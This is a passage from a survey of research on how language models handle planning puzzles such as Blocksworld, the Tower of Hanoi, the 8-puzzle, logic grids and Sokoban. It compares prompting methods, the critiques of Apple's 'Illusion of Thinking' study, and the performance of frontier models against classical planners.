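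They tried the first four on 261 table-to-stack problems with stacks of 3 to 20 blocks. These problems require no search because the goal gives the stacking order. For comparison, they also tried the problem alone and two prompts whose examples contained plans but no reasoning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
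| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| General examples, plans only | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Blocksworld algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Table-to-stack examples, plans only | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Stacking recipe | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

The stacking recipe raised GPT-4's score from 3.8 to 59.3 percent, and the general Blocksworld algorithm raised it to 51.3 percent. Claude 3 Opus did better with the algorithm than with the recipe. These results, from a table by Stechly and colleagues, contradict their claim that only the recipe, the most specific prompt, came anywhere near such an improvement. They argue that this pattern suggests the models match patterns instead of learning a procedure.

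The prompts with bare plans give a baseline for the CoT gain. For GPT-4, the gain was about 45 points with general examples (from 6.1 to 51.3 percent) and about 50 points with table-to-stack examples (from 8.8 to 59.3 percent). Most of the improvement therefore came from the written reasoning, and choosing narrower examples added little.

The kind of reasoning in the prompt mattered. The progression proof and the Blocksworld algorithm use the same example problems, but the proof explains why each move is legal, while the algorithm explains which move to make next. GPT-4 scored 6.9 percent with the proof and 51.3 percent with the algorithm. This fits Kang and colleagues' distinction between carrying out a step and choosing one. It also helps explain why the similar state-tracking prompt of 2023 made so little difference.

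This was an easy test of the algorithm, because table-to-stack problems have no towers to take apart. Across the full range of Blocksworld problems, Stechly and colleagues report no meaningful improvement from the algorithm. GPT-4's score of 51.3 percent therefore shows that it could often carry out the building half of a general procedure, but doesn't show general planning ability.

The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and accuracy fell steeply as the test stacks grew taller, whichever prompt the model received. The averages also don't show this drop. Compounding errors would cause some of it. A 3-block stack takes 4 actions and a 20-block stack takes 38, so a model that got each action right 98 percent of the time would build the short stack 92 percent of the time and the tall one 46 percent.

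Stechly and colleagues argue against this explanation with an arithmetic test. They had models simplify nested expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 different calculations can occur in such expressions, and five models got all of them right when given each one separately. Yet GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the nested expressions fell sharply as they got longer. But each step in a long expression also requires finding the innermost brackets and copying everything else correctly, which the separate calculations didn't test.

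Some procedures did carry over to longer problems. In one task, a coin starts heads up, each person on a list either flips it or leaves it alone, and the model has to say which side ends up showing. With worked examples, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on lists of up to four people and stayed above 90 percent accuracy until the lists reached 31. The model has to track only whether the coin is heads or tails, whereas in Blocksworld it has to track every block.

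Voting among several attempts didn't fix the failures on tall stacks, though it often helps on questions with short answers. Stechly and colleagues generated five plans per problem and chose the most common. For most problems, all five plans were different, so the choice was random.

### Demonstrating search as well as state

Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, replied that the earlier prompts had demonstrated the wrong thing. A worked example usually goes straight to the solution, but a planner has to try moves, notice dead ends and go back. An earlier method, Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT), uses examples that show this kind of search, but Sel and colleagues found that models using it often lost track of the state. Their version, AoT+, periodically restates and labels the state, so the model can return to it without reconstructing it from a long list of moves.

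They also tested each change separately. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on Blocksworld and on Logistics, a domain in which trucks and airplanes deliver packages.

| Prompt | Blocksworld (%) | Logistics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 35 | 14 |
| Search written with human intuition (AoT) | 45 | 24 |
| Search with random exploration | 44 | 24 |
| Search with human intuition and restated states | 84 | 80 |
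| Search with random exploration and restated states (AoT+) | 82 | 80 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from restating the state. The quality of the demonstrated search hardly mattered. The random examples jumped between pieces of a successful attempt and four failed ones before ending with the steps that reach the goal, yet they worked as well as examples that a person had written carefully.

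Restating the state barely helped in Valmeekam and colleagues' test, where the example went straight to the goal. Here, search added only 10 points without restated states and 47 with them. This suggests that a model needs both, because search is useless if the model can't keep track of the state it is searching from. The evidence is weaker than a single experiment varying both features would provide, because it comes partly from comparing two papers with different examples.

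In Sel and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's "chain-of-thought" replies on Blocksworld averaged 67 tokens, about the length of a six-move plan alone. The baseline was therefore close to a direct answer, so the 47-point gain is better read as the value of written reasoning than as the advantage of one kind of reasoning over another. Length alone doesn't explain the gain, though, because AoT+ replies were shorter than AoT replies, averaging 313 tokens compared with 367.

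A model has to be capable enough to follow the demonstration. With AoT+, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 25 to 77 percent on Blocksworld, while the 8-billion-parameter version went from 4 to 5 percent. The Blocksworld problems followed Valmeekam and colleagues' setup and used only a few blocks, so these results don't show whether the method would work on Stechly and colleagues' taller stacks.

A single example can also fix a specific misunderstanding. In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026), Qwen3 14B proposed legal actions more reliably after the researchers added an example explaining when to unstack a block. A gain like this may come from clarifying the rules and have little to do with planning.

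### Sliding tiles without code

The 8-puzzle is a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap, and a move slides a neighboring tile into the gap. It has no rule as simple as putting every block on the table first. The hardest of its 181,440 solvable arrangements take 31 moves. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 puzzles across five levels of difficulty and didn't let them run code.

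One prompt stated the rules and asked only for the list of tiles to move. Another added three solved puzzles, with the board written out after every move. The third solved the same three puzzles by an explicit search that gives each board a score,

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves so far and h is the total distance of the tiles from their goal positions, counted in rows and columns. One example starts from this board:

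```
1 2 3
4 8 5
7 _ 6
```

Tiles 8, 5 and 6 are each one square away from their goal positions, so h is 3. Sliding tile 8 into the gap lowers h to 2, while sliding 7 or 6 raises it to 4. The moves in the example are therefore 8, then 5, then 6.

GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8 percent of the puzzles with the rules alone, 22 percent with worked examples and 30 percent with the search examples. The examples helped no other model. GPT-5-mini also solved 8 percent with the rules alone but fewer with either set of examples, often refusing to answer or asking for clarification. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, with the rules alone, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none.

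All of these except Llama are reasoning models, so the 8 percent is not a direct-answer score. GPT-5-Thinking's improvement therefore shows what a demonstration can add to reasoning that the model already does. The counts are also small, with a difference of four puzzles between worked examples and search examples.

Illegal moves were the most common error for Gemini and Llama. One of Gemini's replies shows how this can happen even when a model writes out every board. After several correct moves, Gemini reached the board on the left and slid tile 6 down. This should have produced the middle board, but Gemini wrote the board on the right, as if tile 2 had also moved down.

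```
Before      Correct     Gemini's
2 1 3       2 1 3       _ 1 3
6 4 7       _ 4 7       2 4 7
_ 5 8       6 5 8       6 5 8
```

Gemini's next move, sliding tile 1 left, was legal on the board it had written but not on the real one. Gemini continued without correcting the error and reported that it had reached the goal. Writing out each state helps only if the states are correct, because after a mistake the model continues from the wrong state just as it would from a correct one.

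Schepanowski and Ling then gave the models up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, each starting from the last valid board. In one condition the prompt included only that board. A second condition added feedback on what had gone wrong, and a third also added the length of the shortest solution. With search examples and the fullest feedback, GPT-5-Thinking solved 68 percent. The solved puzzles took an average of 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves, although 21 moves would have been enough.

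Gemini and GPT-5-mini both peaked at 18 percent, which they reached with only the new board as feedback. More feedback made GPT-5-Thinking worse when the prompt contained ordinary worked examples. Part of the benefit of retrying probably came from the new board, because the program computed it correctly and so removed any earlier mistakes in tracking the state.

In a last test, the program determined which moves were legal. Up to 50 times per puzzle, it showed the model the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, then asked for one move. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every attempt, while GPT-5-mini usually kept moving without reaching a solution until it ran out of moves.

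Schepanowski and Ling attribute this to weak planning. But the prompt didn't show earlier boards, so a model could return to one without being able to detect it, and the reply had to be a single number, so the model couldn't record its plan for later moves. A reasoning model could still have worked out a full solution before naming each move, so the result does count against these models, but it doesn't separate planning from memory as cleanly as the researchers intended.

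### Two planning abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning helps with some parts of planning and not with others in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave 11 open-weight models, with up to 27 billion parameters, 1,040 questions from ACPBench-Hard. This benchmark covers 13 planning domains and eight types of question. Some concern a single action or state change, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others concern all reachable states or all successful plans, such as whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts every successful plan must make true at some point.

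One question, set in a delivery domain, asks for an action that can never become possible. A correct answer is to unload the airplane at a location with no airport, because the airplane can never get there. One model instead named a flight between two airports that the airplane could have made immediately, because the model had wrongly concluded that one of them was not an airport.

The direct prompt showed examples with only answers, and the researchers switched off the models' thinking mode. The chain-of-thought prompt included reasoning in the examples, and thinking mode was on, so these two conditions differed in more than the prompt. In the scratchpad condition, an agent program let the model keep files of states to explore, states visited, dead ends and candidate answers. On 800 of the questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8 percent with direct answers, 62.0 percent with chain-of-thought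 and 53.6 percent with the scratchpad.

To find out what lay behind such averages, Huang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its simplest version gives each test taker one ability, θ, and each question one difficulty, b. The probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

so it is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises toward 1 as ability exceeds it. The version that fitted best has two abilities and multiplies their probabilities:

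p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose a model's first ability exceeds a question's difficulty by 3, while its second falls short by 2. The two probabilities are about 0.95 and 0.12, and their product is 0.11. If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, we would add 3 and −2 instead, which gives a probability of 0.73. The multiplying version fits better, which suggests that a model needs both abilities at once.

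The first ability mattered most for questions about single actions and state changes, and the second for questions about what can be reached. In a regression across all the models, chain-of-thought raised the first ability by 1.81 units on this scale and lowered the second by 0.39. The scratchpad raised the first by 1.97 and lowered the second by 1.19. Larger models were much stronger in the first ability but hardly differed from smaller ones in the second.

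The division into exactly two abilities is less certain than the general contrast. The two-ability version predicted 86.1 percent of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7 percent for the one-ability version. Versions with three or four abilities did slightly better, but Huang and colleagues preferred two, partly for simplicity. The benchmark's division into question types may also have shaped the result.

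The flat result for the second ability also depends heavily on one very hard question type, about actions that can never become possible. Qwen3.5-27B answered only 6.9 percent of these correctly with chain-of-thought, and when nearly every score is close to zero, a small improvement is hard to detect. The same model got 56.9 percent of the questions about reachable facts right, compared with 39.2 percent when listing the actions possible now. So questions about reachability aren't always harder than questions about single actions.

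One further comparison did change only the prompt. Huang and colleagues replaced the general chain-of-thought prompt with one that explicitly asked models to reason about reachable states and necessary facts, but didn't give them a method for working out what can be reached. On the questions the new prompt was meant to help with, most Qwen models improved and all three Gemma models got worse. The smaller Granite model gained 7.2 points and the larger one lost 2.3.

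### Answers inside the model and answers on the page

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the models' internal activations contained information that their outputs did not reflect. They asked Qwen3.5 models whether candidate answers were valid, then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict validity from the activations. The probe was right 66 percent of the time, while the models' output was right 50 percent of the time. In 32 percent of cases, the probe was right and the output was wrong.

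The gap was widest for questions about what an action changes, where the probe reached 88 percent. On two of the three types of question about reachability, the probe reached only about 58 percent. This suggests that the models represent information about state changes that a better prompt could help them use, but less such information about reachability. However, the researchers trained the probe on labeled answers, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses.

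Adding a complete, computed list of reachable facts to the prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on questions about those facts from 56.9 to 70.0 percent. A partial list lowered it to 36.9 percent, perhaps because the model treated missing facts as unreachable. When the model wrote its own program to produce the list, it scored 35.4 percent, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly.

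Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can use such a list but can't produce one, and that only a change in who does the listing affects its ability to produce one. This conclusion is too strong given their other results. The full list didn't help with facts that every plan must make true (53.8 percent without it, 52.3 percent with it). A general procedure in which the model analyzed its failures and tried again raised that score to 65.4 percent, and it raised the model's estimated ability to produce a list about as much as the supplied lists did.

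### From mid-sized models to the strongest

Huang and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They argue that the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one model family because it appeared in three. But all three families consist of small and mid-sized models, and planning ability has improved abruptly among leading models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested models on domains from a 2023 planning competition. GPT-4.1 solved 20 problems with ordinary names and none with disguised names, while GPT-5 solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with disguised names.

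Disguising the problems lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score even less. On the four domains it didn't recognize under their new names, it solved only seven fewer problems in total. It also wrote much longer reasoning on disguised problems, so it seems to have made up for the missing hints by reasoning more. Some of the valid plans in the study had more than 200 steps. A low score from GPT-4 or a 27-billion-parameter model is therefore a poor guide to how many plans the strongest models can complete.

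The weakness that Huang and colleagues found may be a better guide to where the strongest models will still have trouble. A planner needs to find only one route to the goal, but to show that an action can never become possible, a model has to rule out every route. Writing plans doesn't test this, so the strongest models could still share the weakness despite their high scores.

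## Puzzles made larger step by step

To find the size at which a model begins to fail, researchers test it on larger and larger versions of one puzzle and plot its accuracy against size. The program that checks the moves can also locate the first error in a wrong solution. Apple published the most disputed of these accuracy curves in June 2025.

### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to bring the whole stack to the third peg. Before the largest disk can move there, the other n − 1 must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to sit on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number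 of moves, then

M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

Solutions to the other puzzles grow more slowly. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap places along a row with one empty square, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and an actor may be with someone else's agent only if the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges two stacks of blocks into a single stack that interleaves them.

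The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens and took 25 samples at each puzzle size. A solution with any illegal move counted as wrong, but a correct solution didn't have to be the shortest. The models without thinking could still write out their working, so the researchers were comparing long reasoning with short reasoning rather than testing direct answers.

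On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and accuracy fell to zero for both kinds on large ones. The same pattern held when both kinds had the same total number of tokens. Ordinary models write shorter replies, so they could make more attempts within that total, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right. That rule is realistic for planning, where a checker can pick out the plan that works.

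As the puzzles got larger, the reasoning traces grew longer until accuracy was close to collapse, then got shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. This drop was sharpest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude.

Including the standard recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help either, and models still failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. They report the same result for Checker Jumping, but the procedure they supplied there is a search that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to do all the searching, so only the Hanoi result tests execution separately from search.

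Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, welcomed the paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) as further evidence that the models can't reason reliably beyond the kinds of problems they were trained on. Others attributed the results to flaws in the experiment.

### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that a long enough list of moves doesn't fit into a model's reply. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the final list alone takes this much space:

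| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million |

With 64,000 tokens, no model could list the moves for 13 disks, but Apple had tested up to 20. Failures above 12 disks are therefore meaningless, and the revised paper leaves out all results above that size. Results at 12 disks are also doubtful, because a model that wrote the list in both its trace and its answer would exceed the limit.

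But the models collapsed at around eight disks, where the list of moves is short. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stop early even when they don't have to, citing a reply that broke off with a note that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. Apple's data on first errors are evidence against this being the main cause. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks at around move 100. Abbreviating a list only leaves moves out, so it wouldn't explain illegal moves. But the researchers discarded replies in the wrong format, which may have removed some abbreviated lists from the data.

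Two replications had similar results. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested Claude and DeepSeek models on up to eight disks with a limit of 30,000 tokens. Accuracy collapsed even though no reply reached the limit, but they ran each condition only once. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, divided the puzzle into short stages and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves at each stage. Over ten runs per size, its success rate still fell sharply at around eight disks.

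Another objection was that a model picks its tokens partly at random, so a long list gives it many chances to pick a bad one. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2 percent under normal sampling. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but there could still be a small chance of error at each step, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

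### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

The second major objection, that some of the puzzles had no solution, was correct. With a boat for k people, where k is 2 or 3, the puzzle has a solution only if there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. Apple used a boat for three with six or more pairs and counted every reply to those puzzles as a failure. The revised paper keeps only the cases with fewer than six pairs.

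The models Apple tested had mostly failed by then, starting at three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues therefore stand by their conclusion in the revised paper. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, so not all reasoning models of 2025 failed at three pairs.

Gemini also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but it used the most tokens and failed most often with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back. Repeating it brings 100 pairs over in 197 crossings, and nobody is ever separated from their agent. With a boat for three, pairs have to split up and few sequences of crossings are safe, so finding a solution requires search, even though the solution is shorter.

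Lawsen also found a flaw in Blocks World. Apple's original prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, but the checker accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the instruction may have spent effort on the harder task of finding the shortest solution, which earned no extra credit. The prompt printed in the revised paper no longer asks for a minimum. The paper also appeared under its original title in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

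### Printing the moves with a program

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a function that prints the solution for 15 disks. The solution has 32,767 moves, but the models usually produced a correct function in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The request was for the programming language Lua; in Python, such a function looks like this:

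```
def solve(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        solve(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

So the models knew the method even though they failed to list the moves. This is weak evidence that they can formulate a new problem, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginning programmers, and a model can write this function from memory without using the rules in the prompt. If a new rule banned direct moves from the first peg to the third, the function would print illegal moves, while a formal statement of the puzzle would need one extra condition for a solver to find the new solution.

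Shojaee and colleagues reply that using programs defeats the purpose of the test, just as using software would defeat the purpose of an exam on doing integrals by hand. They accept that tools become valuable when no known program exists and the model has to work one out.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, let models write Python for all four of Apple's puzzles. They tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and Qwen 3 with and without thinking, five times at each puzzle size. When the models listed the moves themselves, none solved the Tower of Hanoi with nine disks or more. With Python, all of them solved it every time up to 13 disks.

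The models differed more on Blocks World. With Python, the two reasoning models succeeded in all five runs at every size from 3 to 13 blocks, while Qwen 3 without thinking succeeded in two runs at each size and DeepSeek-V3 in one. A program that works for three blocks usually works for 13, so success depends mainly on whether the program is correct, not on the size of the puzzle. A wrong program can also be worse than no program. V3 solved four out of five three-block puzzles by listing the moves itself, but only one out of five with Python.

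Some of the other scores are suspicious. With Python, R1 solved River Crossing in four out of five runs at every size, including 7 to 13 pairs. Song and colleagues say they used Apple's boat sizes, but those larger puzzles can't be solved with those boats, so either the boat was bigger or the checker accepted invalid answers. In Checker Jumping, all four models failed in every run, even with Python and only three checkers of each color. That board has 140 possible arrangements, which a correct program could search almost instantly. The models may have written faulty programs, but such uniform failure could also mean a fault in the prompt or the checker.

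### Following a plan someone else supplies

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the models in Apple's study had the right plan for the Tower of Hanoi, because they followed it correctly for many moves before making a mistake. To study execution without planning, the researchers gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, a model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3 32B, answering without reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, it had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

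Models also became less accurate on later turns when the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. Larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones, but reasoning models were not affected.

The benefit of written steps was even clearer when a model received many words in one turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed with as few as four words. R1 managed more than 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

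These numbers are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on exact reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports that accuracy on a state-tracking task fell from 78 percent at 10 steps to 34 percent at 30 and below 10 percent at 50, and it recommends handing such work to a program after about 20 steps. However, a running total is only one number, while a puzzle has many pieces to track. The number of steps a model can manage depends on what it has to track as well as on the model.

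*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example of an execution error. Qwen3 4B, answering without its thinking mode, listed the first 22 moves of the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly. Move 23 should have moved the smallest disk, which makes every odd-numbered move on the shortest route, but the model tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. More invalid moves followed, and the reply ended at move 63 with a claim that the puzzle was solved. The shortest solution takes 63 moves for six disks and 127 for seven.

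Models can fail even when they don't have to track the disks themselves. Su and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without reasoning, make one move at a time while a program blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models failed at smaller sizes than when they wrote the whole list at once, often because they went in loops. The models in Schepanowski and Ling's sliding-tile test behaved similarly, but here the prompt included all earlier moves, so a missing record can't explain the loops. Writing the full list may be easier because a model can recite a familiar sequence from start to finish.

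### Logic grids with short answers

In a logic grid, the difficulty can grow enormously while the answer stays short. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 such puzzles. Each has N houses in a row and M attributes, such as the owner's name, drink and hobby, and each value of an attribute belongs to exactly one house. With N! ways to assign each attribute, the number of possible grids is

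(N!)ᴹ

The seating puzzle with Ann, Bob, Cy and Dee is a grid with four houses and one attribute, so it has 4! = 24 possible arrangements. The largest puzzles, with six houses and six attributes, have about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ possible arrangements, although the answer has only 36 cells. To make a puzzle, a program fills in a random grid, lists clues that are true of it, and removes as many as it can while keeping the solution unique.

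The prompt contained one example and asked for reasoning. The table gives the percentage of puzzles with every cell correct, grouped by the number of possible grids.

| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (best of three runs) | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
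| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Reasoning models had a small advantage on the easiest puzzles and a very large one on the next two groups. The answers are too short for output limits to explain the decline on the largest grids. The puzzles also have no well-known solution method that a model could recite.

The number of possible grids is only a rough measure of difficulty, since one good clue can rule out most of them. Lin and colleagues also ran each puzzle through Z3 and counted conflicts, the points where the solver reaches a contradiction and has to backtrack. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 reasoning tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, its traces stopped getting longer. Apple's puzzles showed a similar limit on effort, but there effort also declined.

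More attempts were a poor substitute for longer reasoning. With 128 tries per puzzle, GPT-4o got at least one right on 69.1 percent of the puzzles, compared with 31.7 percent for a single try. But picking out the correct try required the answer key. Voting among 32 tries solved only 38.0 percent of the puzzles, and asking the model to check its own work solved 33.0 percent. On the largest grids, GPT-4o got at least one of 128 tries right on only 7 percent of the puzzles.

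### One box in a corridor

Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, went to the other extreme and removed nearly all choice. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They reduced it to a corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between:

```
#######
#@ $ .#
#######
```

The player (@) pushes the box ($) to the goal (.) by moving right three times. Every puzzle in the set can be solved by moving in one direction the right number of times. The corridors range from 5 to 100 squares and come in four orientations.

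DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b all became unreliable when the solution took more than about 25 to 30 moves. The usual mistake was miscounting. The models also got stuck repeating the same reasoning step until they reached the 32,768-token limit, so a higher limit might have changed some results. Their reasoning traces kept getting longer as the corridor did, without the drop in effort seen in Apple's experiments, which also tested R1. That drop therefore doesn't happen on all hard puzzles.

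In a second setting, GPT-5-mini wrote only the PDDL problem file, as in *LLM+P*, and could revise it after an error. Accuracy declined more gradually, but the improvement was modest. Only seven syntax errors occurred in 320 runs. Most failures came from valid files that described the wrong map, so the planner's solution stopped short of the goal or went past it. Vertical corridors, which put each square on a new line, were harder than horizontal ones.

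The planner couldn't detect these mistakes because a corridor of the wrong length is also a valid puzzle. The hard part of this puzzle is reading the map, which the model has to do with either method. A formulation saves the model from searching, but this puzzle needs no search, so the result doesn't show that planners help little with real Sokoban, where a wrong push can leave a box permanently stuck.

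### Where the limits lay in 2026

Newer models can solve much larger problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* tested models on 360 newly generated problems, 45 from each of eight planning domains. Its Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with a maximum of five in PlanBench's usual Blocksworld tests. The models received the problems in PDDL and had to find plans without tools. The table compares two of them with Scorpion Maidu, the strongest classical planner in the study, which had 30 minutes per problem.

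| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic (elevators) | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 |

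Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the three planners in the study. It still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. GPT-5 wrote a 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem. A general limit of 25, 50 or even 255 moves therefore no longer applies to the strongest models.

The models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats the same few actions many times. This fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's success with 100 pairs in River Crossing. The gap in Miconic probably has to do with length, because an elevator can deliver its passengers one after another. Sokoban requires real search, and both models solved a third of its problems, while the planner solved about half. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table before building the goal, so its success with large problems partly reflects a good rule rather than a large search.

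The models needed far more computing power than the planner to produce these plans. The planner runs on one processor core and typically takes seconds, while the models need large clusters of specialized chips and sometimes used all 65,536 available reasoning tokens. The problems also accepted any valid plan, and classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest.

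Models of similar age can also differ greatly. Gemini 3 Flash could nearly always solve PlanBench's smaller problems on its own, but *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* found that GPT-5.4 did much worse on them alone than with a planner.

### What a size curve can separate

*Improving Reachability on Reasoning Puzzles*, a 2026 conference paper, lists three possible reasons for a collapse: the model can't find a procedure, can't follow it faithfully, or faces too many steps. Any of these could produce a curve that drops to zero.

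In the Tower of Hanoi, even a constant error rate per move makes accuracy drop steeply, because each new disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.5 percent of the time will solve 73 percent of puzzles with six disks, 28 percent with eight and fewer than 1 percent with ten. But Apple's results don't fit a constant rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect on five disks. If that means 95 percent, the same error rate per move would give about 66 percent on eight disks, where its accuracy was close to zero. Individual moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. Researchers can infer this from the overall accuracy curve only if they also know the number of moves at each size.

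Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan, which separates failures of execution from failures of search. Another way to separate them is to compare puzzles that have long, repetitive solutions with puzzles that have short solutions that are hard to find. A model that solves the first kind but fails the second has trouble with search. The reverse pattern would suggest trouble with execution or a limit on output length.

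If a list of moves is legal but stops before the puzzle is solved, the model may have run out of tokens or declined to continue. Asking for the next few moves can show whether it is able to produce them. If the list contains an illegal move, for example at position 40, the model made an execution error, regardless of how long the full solution would have been.

Scoring flaws are the easiest to miss, because an unsolvable puzzle and a broken checker both produce the zeros that researchers expect on large puzzles. Running a solver on every puzzle before the test would have caught the impossible River Crossing cases. Running the solver's solutions through the checker would also show whether a score of zero in Checker Jumping comes from the models' mistakes or from a faulty checker.

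## Writing the problem out before solving it in words

A model can also write a problem out and then solve it in ordinary text, without handing it to a solver. In this approach, the prompt includes an instruction to list the givens, the goal and the constraints before starting on the solution. The result is still a chain of thought, but the prompt specifies what comes first, which "think step by step" does not.

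Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, illustrate the idea with a shopping problem. An apple costs $2, a pear costs one and a half times as much, and Eve wants to eat more healthily. What do two apples and two pears cost? After "think step by step", a model can begin anywhere. It may work out that two apples cost $4 before it considers the pears, or it may comment on Eve's diet. If it has to write the problem out first, its reply might begin like this:

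```
Given: one apple costs $2
Given: one pear costs 1.5 times as much as an apple
Goal: the price of two apples and two pears
```

The model then calculates that a pear costs $3 and the total is $10. The arithmetic is the same either way, but here the goal is in the text before the first calculation. For the seating puzzle with Ann, Bob, Cy and Dee, the list would also include the rules, including the unstated one that two people can't share a chair.

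Such a list could help by making a requirement of that kind explicit. It could also help merely because the model writes more before it answers.

### Separating the plan from the calculation

Alongside their survey, Sprague and colleagues tested whether the benefit of chain-of-thought comes from setting a problem up or from working it through. They gave four models the same questions in five settings:

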